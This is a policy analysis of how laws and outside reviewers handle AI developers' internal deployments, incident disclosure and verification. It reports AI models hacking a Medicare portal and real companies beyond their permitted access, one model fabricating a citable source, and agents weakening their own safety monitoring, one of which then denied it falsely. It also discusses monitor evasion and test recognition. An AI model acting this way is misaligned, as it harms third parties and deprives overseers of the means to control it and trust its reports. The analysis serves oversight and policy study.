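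This gives every large developer a reason to promise little in its legal framework and put more ambitious commitments elsewhere. There is no evidence that OpenAI wrote its framework with that aim, but lawyers would probably recommend such caution. The legal framework is the better place to start for a reader who wants to know what OpenAI must do rather than what it intends to do.

### Three gaps in the rules

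In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps in how these laws treat internal deployment: unclear scope, assessments at fixed points, and regulators' lack of information. Changes since then have narrowed the third gap the most.

Neither California nor New York defines "extensive" internal use, so developers can't be sure whether it depends on the number of employees, the amount of computing, or how far the company relies on the results. This ambiguity has a limited effect because the word appears only in the requirement to describe how the developer reviews its safeguards. The duty to send summaries isn't limited to extensive use. Kwon and Casper suggest defining scope by what a system does, such as working on sensitive infrastructure, or by how much computing its use consumes. Defining it by what the system does matches the danger better, but a regulator could check the amount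 of computing more easily.

Fixed assessments suit products that change when a new version comes out, but staff can keep training an internal model on the company's code, connect it to new tools, and create several variants of it. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February. By March the system's abilities may be quite different, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it has no duty to update its disclosures before the next quarterly summary.

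To avoid this, the EU Code requires an update when a model's risks change materially, for example because it has gained new tools. The provider still judges what is material. OpenAI commits to considering an update to the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, but it can decide against one if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Auditors in Illinois will also look at a system at one point in time each year, although they can examine records of what happened between audits.

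Regulators' lack of information is arguably the most serious gap. Customers, journalists and researchers can examine a public model, but an official may not know that an internal one exists. New York and California receive summaries but not the underlying evaluation data or logs. If a developer wrote that its monitors were effective, the state could not easily find out whether they missed 2% or 20% of dangerous actions.

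The New York office must publish a list of the large developers that register with it. California has no register, but its officials can use New York's list because the two states' thresholds are the same. Neither state will learn from the list which models the companies use internally.

Kwon and Casper were right that none of the laws they studied provided for independent verification of developers' summaries. Illinois has since required audits, though not before 2028, and the Commission can now use its powers to evaluate models. The New York attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. These changes give regulators more ways to investigate, but the Commission still has to know what to ask about. Insiders may be the only people who can tell a regulator what to look for, and New York removed the section that would have protected them.

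### The case for light duties

One good argument from opponents of stricter rules is that no one yet has a reliable standard for judging whether a leading model is safe. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the Illinois audits would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI's admission that its safety cases fall well short of those in aviation supports this argument. An auditor can check whether a company held the review it had promised, but it is much harder to judge whether the reviewers reached the right answer.

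Broad duties could also slow useful research. Employees constantly modify experimental models, and if every modification required a new assessment, they would spend much of their time on paperwork. Kwon and Casper, who want more oversight, accept that rules with the wrong scope could discourage beneficial experiments.

There are also good reasons for secrecy. A risk assessment of an unreleased model may explain which safeguards the model can defeat, which would help a thief or a competitor. The California Legislature gave public safety as its reason for keeping the reports confidential. Developers may also write more frankly when they know that the public, and lawyers looking for evidence, won't read the reports. Cooley warns its clients that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits.

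Regulators may not be ready for more information either. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other staff at the department were already working on the law, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reported that more would join the office within months. Still, if several companies sent every evaluation log to a small office, the logs would become a valuable target for hackers well before anyone could analyse them.

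These arguments are stronger against publishing everything or prescribing particular safeguards than against letting a qualified official see the evidence behind a summary. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit trial protocols before testing on people. Both industries have trade secrets. Those regulators have many more experts than DIGIT does, but that is a reason for DIGIT to hire experts rather than rely on summaries indefinitely.

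Kwon and Casper suggest keeping the confidential reports and adding the underlying data and methods to them. New York could take steps toward this without another law, because the RAISE Act lets its regulator consider additional reporting requirements.

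## When internal controls find a problem, who outside is told?

A reporting deadline has little effect until the developer notices the incident. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that their models had broken into other organisations' computers weeks or months earlier. Each company then had to decide whom to tell and how soon.

Four dates matter in each case: when the event happened, when the developer detected it, when the developer told those affected or the authorities, and when the public learned of it. How quickly the developer detects an event depends mainly on its monitoring, while how quickly it then notifies others depends on its procedures and its willingness to admit a mistake. The developer may have good reason to delay public disclosure until the victim has repaired the weakness.

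| Case (2026 unless stated) | Event | Developer detected it | Those affected heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI: three other Australian sites | June | Mid-August | Date unknown | September 24, from the prime minister |
| Anthropic: three evaluation incidents | Earliest in April, others unknown | July 24 | July 27 | July 30 |
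| OpenAI: dormant German wiki | Spring | Unknown | Unknown | Early September, from Reuters |
| OpenAI: file uploaded to create a citation | October 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | September 16 |
| OpenAI: agents weakened monitoring | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | October 20 |

### The Medicare breach

In June, OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and gained non-public access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's apology, reports that the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote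 its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Nobody noticed at the time. After the Hugging Face attack became public in July, OpenAI searched billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12. That date comes from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) gives August 11, which may be the same day in American time.)

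OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning in a mailbox for security tip-offs from the public. The responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, said that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency's security team saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about it that weekend. Anthony Albanese told the public in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and objected to both the delay and the choice of mailbox.

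The widely quoted figure of 84 days counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The actual time was just under 83 days. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew of the breach, so it could not have warned anyone before August.

Services Australia had not detected the intrusion itself, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. The agency has also been slow to report its own data breaches. Auditors found that it reported 117 of 165 breaches to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Those breaches involved personal information, so they are not directly comparable, but OpenAI's 29 days was shorter than most of those delays.

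The official accounts also changed. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in its September 28 statement it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, initially described the agents' contact with the three other sites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said that its agents had obtained configuration data from two of those sites and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at the third.

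### Anthropic's review of past evaluations

OpenAI's July 21 disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to find its own incidents. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. According to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*, Anthropic suspended those evaluations the same day, identified three incidents on July 24, and told the affected organisations on July 27. It also told Irregular, the company that had run the evaluations for it. Anthropic published its account on July 30.

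All three incidents happened in exercises where Claude had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account at length:

- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
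- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package library removed it about an hour later. The model then used credentials from a security company to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and gained access to a third organisation. It stopped when it recognised that the system was real.

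Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models had a goal of its own. Most of them wrongly believed they were still in a simulation. But Opus 4.7 continued its attack after concluding that the environment was probably real, which is harder to attribute to the configuration error.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Spot checks would probably have missed the problem. Even if ten runs had been involved, a random sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 7% chance of including any of them. To find such rare events, a developer has to keep all its records and search all of them.

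Anthropic took 12 to 16 weeks to detect the April incident, longer than OpenAI took to detect the Medicare breach. But Anthropic warned the victims within three days of finding the incidents, while OpenAI took 29 days. Some of that difference is understandable, because OpenAI had far more runs to search and more incidents to investigate. But OpenAI had already recorded the Medicare breach and didn't need to finish the search before telling Services Australia.

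The evidence for Anthropic's speed is also weaker. The dates come from Anthropic's own account, and because it did not name the three organisations, outsiders cannot easily ask them when they heard. The July list was not final. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of a model entering someone else's systems without permission.

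### The cases OpenAI chose to publish

Other incidents became public without the developer disclosing them. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The company acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after others had made it public.

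OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, explains how the company will decide which misbehaviour to disclose. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a little more investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

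Tom's Hardware points out that cases that affect a third party go on this slow track, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible". The cases with firm targets are therefore mostly those that harmed nobody outside the company. Publishing the details of a break-in could help someone repeat it, which is a reason to delay the public report, but a victim needs its own, much shorter deadline. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days before it published the framework, and the announcement did not appear to mention the breach.

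The framework came with six cases. In the oldest, from October 2025, a model could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a public hosting service and later tried to cite the file as a source, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The public heard about this 11 months later. OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in all six cases in the previous six months. Taken literally, that would mean it noticed this one in March 2026 at the earliest.

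By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. This count is a poor measure of how often the models misbehave. OpenAI had warned that its first six reports were not a complete list and did not show the full range of severity. The increase from six to 19 in a month may only reflect staff working through a backlog.

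On October 20, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that OpenAI thought the behavior could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. This kind of failure is a particular concern for developers that rely on monitoring to learn about incidents, since a weakened monitor may also miss what the agent does next.

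### Would California have required a report?

California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Only one, a model using deception against its developer's controls or monitoring, requires no actual harm. The table shows how the definition applies to the Medicare breach and to the agent that denied weakening its monitoring.

| Deciding fact | Medicare breach | Agent that denied weakening monitoring |
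|---|---|---|
| Did it cause death, injury or catastrophic damage? | No | None reported |
| Did the model deceive its developer? | None reported | Yes, unless the denial was an honest error |
| Did the deception undermine controls or monitoring? | None reported | Only if the denial helped to weaken the monitoring or keep it weak |
| Was it outside a test designed to provoke deception? | Yes | Apparently, since the instructions were routine |
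| Did it show a materially higher catastrophic risk? | Doubtful | Depends on what the agent could do unobserved |
| Is a report due? | Probably not | Possibly |

The Medicare breach appears to fall outside SB 53's reporting requirement, although it seems like the sort of event such a law should cover, because a model hacked a government system without being told to. The harm was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The law's definition also concerns models that deceive their own developer, and this model got past Services Australia's restrictions. The breach could qualify if OpenAI's logs showed that the model had hidden its actions from the company's monitors and that this revealed a much more dangerous ability.

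In the October case, it matters whether the agent lied before or after engineers restored the monitoring. Suppose the agent openly turned down the monitoring because it misread an instruction, and gave a false account only after engineers had restored it. The lie would be troubling, but it would not have undermined anything. If the lie instead persuaded engineers to leave the monitoring weak for another week, the agent would have used deception against a control. OpenAI would then have to judge the risk based on how capable the model was and what systems it could reach during that week. The other agent, which weakened monitoring but is not reported to have lied about it, would probably fall outside the definition however long the monitoring was weak.

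Even a report to California would not have warned Services Australia. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders also cannot find out whether OpenAI reported the October case.

### Investigating first or warning first

OpenAI said it spent the 29 days between detection and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A developer that searches billions of runs will find many suspicious events that turn out to be harmless, and if it warned about each one, recipients would soon stop reading the warnings. A vague warning can also waste the victim's time. Services Australia needed several days to confirm the vulnerability even with a description of what the model had done.

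Publicity carries another risk. The tabled documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. If OpenAI had announced it before the agency repaired the portal, other attackers would have known where to look.

These are better arguments for delaying a public announcement than for delaying a private message. OpenAI could have reported the portal's weakness before it knew everything the model had taken. While it investigated, anyone else could have found the same weakness, and Services Australia had no reason to change the credentials or examine its records. The notice was still unreliable after the extra month, given what OpenAI later said about credentials.

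An early warning can contain some errors, as long as the sender marks what is uncertain and corrects it later. OpenAI now accepts this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company would notify affected parties immediately, send regular updates, and review its agents' testing back to November 2025.

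Until governments legislate, outside notification depends mostly on developers' promises. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On November 10 the government announced it would legislate. A new regulator could penalise companies that fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Albanese called the direct effects of the OpenAI breach minor but said a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious.

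The government has not yet set a deadline. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions an existing Australian requirement that firms disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, which could serve as a model. If the 72 hours had started on August 12, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. The rule would not have affected the 54 days before that. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged staff for urgent review. It could test that claim by replaying the June run through this monitoring and publishing the result.

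A deadline that starts at detection also gives companies a reason to look less hard for incidents, because they will then have fewer to report. The threat of prosecution could make this worse. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, and its review suggested making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its models. The review also recommended exploring protections for those who report incidents and near misses. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, the announcement did not address limits on how authorities could use the information in such reports. Without some limit, a company's lawyers may advise it to wait until it is certain before reporting, and the victim would again find out last.

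## Can outsiders check a developer's internal controls?

Laws that require developers to report incidents depend on developers looking for incidents and describing them honestly. To check whether a developer does this, an outsider needs access to its systems and records, freedom to choose what to test, and enough technical skill to run the tests. The outsider also needs the right to publish the results, and someone has to be able to impose consequences if the results are bad.

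With even a little access, outsiders can answer questions that they couldn't answer from a written summary. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor misses 2% of dangerous actions, and a regulator suspects that the figure is 20%. A tester who ran 50 simulated dangerous actions past the monitor would expect about one miss at the 2% rate and ten at the 20% rate. If the rate were 20%, the chance of seeing two or fewer misses would be about 0.1%. The tester must be free to choose the actions, because the developer could otherwise supply 50 that it knows the monitor will catch.

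METR and two government institutes have tested developers' safeguards. They had the skill and some of the access they needed, but none could force a developer to act on the findings.

### METR's reviews

METR has examined Anthropic's controls in two ways. One was a review of the company's Sabotage Risk Report, an assessment of the risk that Anthropic's models might covertly undermine the work it gives them. Charnock and colleagues write that Anthropic shared "pre-existing internal materials" for the review and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. A review like this can find gaps in the company's reasoning, but it is less likely to find a weakness that nobody at Anthropic has noticed, because the reviewers work from what the staff already know.

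David Rein of METR later tested the controls directly by attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring and securing its agents. Working as an outsider, he found several new vulnerabilities in three weeks, which is good evidence that developers overlook weaknesses in their own monitoring. But he tested only part of the system, and Charnock and colleagues do not say in their summary how serious the vulnerabilities were or whether Anthropic fixed them.

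In 2026 METR also published the first assessment of internal deployment risk across several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Comparing the companies lets a reviewer tell whether one is unusually careless, which is hard to judge from a single company's documents. To rely less on each company's own evaluations, METR is developing tests of whether an agent can get past a monitoring system unnoticed.

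All this access was voluntary. A company that expected an embarrassing result could have refused, and it can refuse next time.

### Government tests of unreleased classifiers

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had let government testers try non-public versions of their classifiers. The testers came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The testers found several ways to get past the classifiers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

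This is the clearest case of an outside review changing a developer's controls. The testers could try their own attacks instead of only reading about the company's tests. However, the published accounts come from the companies, which also decided what to fix.

Britain's AISI now has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, which could have reported problems privately. Transformer says CAISI's technical staff are among the best in Washington.

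CAISI's main weakness is that it has little influence. It seems to have tested Anthropic's strongest models days before the US government forced the company to suspend them in June 2026, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. That month the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Neither the government nor the AI companies are legally required to heed its advice. President Trump's June executive order on AI security kept pre-release testing voluntary and explicitly ruled out mandatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

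AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. If a developer ignored a weakness AISI had found, the institute could warn other parts of the British government but could not order the developer to fix it.

### What should developers disclose, and to whom?

Outside tests happen only occasionally, so Charnock and colleagues also propose regular reports. Developers would report whenever their internal use of AI changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The reports would cover four subjects, and the public version would omit the most sensitive details.

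| Subject | Examples of what to report | For the public | For trusted reviewers and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; how much computing they use | Broad differences and benchmark scores | Detailed computing figures; links between unreleased models |
| Usage | Which tasks models do; how long they work without human direction | General kinds of task | The specific training processes in which models work, and their autonomy there |
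| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards exist; how the developer has tried to defeat them | A general or redacted account | Details of monitors and test results |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; how staff report problems; who has access | A summary of the rules | Details of staff access and audits |

Trusted reviewers would include independent evaluators such as METR, and regulators would include California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office. Charnock and colleagues mostly treat these as a single audience, although only regulators can impose penalties. They also let companies decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure are clearer, so a cautious company could follow the scheme and still publish very little.

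If a company cannot answer everything, they would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- Which safeguards cover the internal models?
- What share of changes to the process that trains its leading models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is probably the most useful because its answer is a number, which a reviewer could compare with the company's code records. A statement that "appropriate safeguards" exist gives the reviewer little to check.

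Outsiders can also learn from details about timing. Anthropic disclosed that it had allowed 24 hours for alignment tests before making Claude Mythos Preview widely available to staff. This shows that the company had a checkpoint, and lets outsiders ask whether a day was long enough. A day would not have been enough to find every problem with OpenAI's long-running model, because some of its failures appeared only in extended use.

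### Trade secrets and evasion

Companies have reason to worry about such reports. If one shows that a developer has suddenly given much more computing power to an internal model, a competitor might guess that something important is coming and speed up its own work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish relative or summary figures and give exact ones only to regulators or to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. Developers could publish information about how models are related after a short delay.

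This is a convincing answer for most commercial secrets. Developers already publish some similar information when they choose to. OpenAI said its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug a training run, and Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. If a company can announce these things, it can probably tell the public in general terms what its internal models do.

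Evasion is a harder problem, because a description of a monitor may help someone get around it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between methods that shape a model's behaviour in training, which developers can usually describe safely, and safeguards that catch particular violations. They would share the details of the safeguards only with trusted reviewers, through encrypted transfers or similar channels.

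Sharing details of the controls with reviewers instead of publishing them protects fairly well against attackers who read public reports. It protects less well against theft, because every reviewer who holds a copy is another target. It also offers little protection against a misaligned model inside the company, which may have access to the monitor's code. Companies could reduce the risk of theft by having reviewers work on company computers, but the company could then see what the reviewers were looking for.

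If a review is confidential, the public has to trust that the reviewers were thorough. A reasonable compromise would be to let reviewers publish their conclusion and say what they had access to, while withholding the details of any weakness until the company has fixed it.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify without access to the models, but argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports leave a written record that could embarrass a company if the truth came out later. This argument is weaker for internal use, where outsiders may never learn the truth. Charnock and colleagues also cite METR's warning that companies may examine themselves less closely if they have to disclose what they find.

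### How much can developers check themselves?

The Trump administration would leave most of the checking to companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that six of them signed a one-page accord on September 29, an approach Trump called "self-policing". They promised to monitor their models and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor of its own choosing by December 31 and to aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

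The best argument for relying on internal controls is that most of the expertise is inside the companies. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, which owns nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. An internal team can also monitor a model every day, while an outside evaluator sees it for a few weeks. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends strengthening internal controls by creating a team to supervise internal deployment and a separate board to oversee decisions about it.

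Hatheway draws the opposite conclusion from her figures. She argues that if nearly everyone who can test a model works for the companies that build models, truly independent testing is unlikely and real enforcement is lacking. Her figures arguably support both sides, because they explain why outsiders struggle to check developers and why this should worry the public.

A more serious problem with self-policing is that developers benefit from reassuring results. If a company's rules require expensive safeguards or a pause once a model has a dangerous capability, managers will be under pressure to declare that the model lacks it. This pressure can affect the outcome even if nobody lies. Suppose a fair test would classify a model as dangerous 70% of the time, so the model would pass a single test 30% of the time. If the company ran three independent versions of the test and relied on the most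 favourable result, the model would pass about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Each version might be defensible on its own, so an outsider who read only the final report could easily miss that the company had picked the best result.

Competition also makes voluntary promises harder to keep. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, argues that there is "too much of a collective action problem" for such promises to hold, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Anthropic's retreat from its 30-day retention rule is a small example.

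### Private verifiers or government inspectors?

People who want outside checks disagree about who should do them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to license competing private organisations. These could improve their methods as the technology changed, without waiting for Congress to update one test written into law. The government could revoke the licence of any organisation that did poor work.

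Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led work on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that she bases this on the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. She is right that finding a fault doesn't fix it. Outside testers could still be useful if they had to report serious faults to a regulator who could order the developer to fix them.

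Government inspectors could combine the two jobs. In June, OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to test the most powerful models before release, alongside independent audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of that plan, notes that there are only about five leading developers and suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. But CAISI currently has few staff and tools, which would limit how effective mandatory testing could be.

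Government inspectors may also face political pressure, even if no AI company pays them. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Inspectors would need protection from dismissal and a right to publish, neither of which CAISI has had.

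Anthropic's proposals have moved towards closer inspection. The draft bill that leaked in October would have let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only a judge, acting at the Commerce Department's request, could have halted a model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside companies. He also wanted companies to be required to assess risks before using advanced models internally, and the government to be able to block unsafe models.

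The evidence supports letting some outsiders test internal controls, because METR and the government institutes found weaknesses that developers had missed. This evidence does not show whether private verifiers or government inspectors would do better. The two institutes have mostly tested safeguards for public products, and Rein's three weeks at Anthropic are a very small sample of what private reviewers might do inside a company.

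### The comparison with financial auditing

Financial auditors regularly examine companies' secrets, so confidentiality alone is a poor reason for AI developers to keep outside reviewers out. Charnock and colleagues point out that auditors already exchange sensitive documents through secure channels, and developers could use the same ones. They also cite research which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, so a developer might improve its controls before the reviewers arrived.

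The comparison with financial auditing works less well for judging whether those controls are good enough. Accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue or debt, but AI verifiers would have to make the subjective judgements that opponents of the Illinois audits complained about. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have verifiers judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it.

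Auditors can also confirm a bank balance with the bank, and checking the balance does not change it, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Test results could therefore mislead an evaluator even when the company is completely honest. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want developers to report how their internal models score on tests of their ability to recognise when they are being tested.

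AI verifiers would also have far fewer possible clients than accounting firms, which can look for new ones among thousands of companies. If there are only five leading AI developers, a verifier that lost one would lose a fifth of its possible clients. Anthropic's October draft prohibited payment for favourable results, but a verifier would still want to be hired again the next year. Paying verifiers from a common fund and letting the government assign them to companies would address that incentive more directly.

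### Access under the three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who would examine a company's systems and when.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
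| Status in early December 2026 | Under revision since its introduction in July | Newly introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who examines the company | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| When | Continuously, for the largest developers | Before the release of an advanced model | Before internal or external deployment |
| Power to stop a model | Emergency orders, which can cover internal use | Refusal to approve a release | Blocking of models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

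The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier could see unredacted records and assessments at any time. A company that broke these rules could have to pay up to $1 million per violation per day, so refusing access for 30 days could cost $30 million, which is 30 times California's maximum for one violation.

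Access to records would let a verifier see how a developer calculated a 2% miss rate. The summary does not say whether the verifier could also run its own attacks on the monitor, which would be the better test. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence that gives verifiers the right to test a company's models and safeguards.

A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. These emergency powers would not apply if a verifier found that a monitor missed far too much but created no imminent danger. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies fix such problems earlier.

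The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how independent the verifiers are from the AI industry. These reports would help Congress notice if verifiers became too friendly with developers, but the verifiers would still depend on developers to hire them.

Trahan has since changed other parts of the bill. The new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trahan had not released the full text by late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so the rules on access may have changed too.

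The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. This would give the regulator leverage, because the company would earn nothing from customers until it got approval. However, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, the approval concerns release, so a developer that kept its strongest model for its own staff might not need approval and would have one more reason to keep the model in-house.

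The SAFE AI Act deals with internal use most directly. Government evaluators would test a model before staff could use it, and the model would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. For evaluators to do this well, CAISI would have to be much larger and freer to publish than it was in 2026.

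The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress passed it in January 2027, most of those measures wouldn't apply to companies until July 2028. The first yearly audit period in Illinois would already have begun by then. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.
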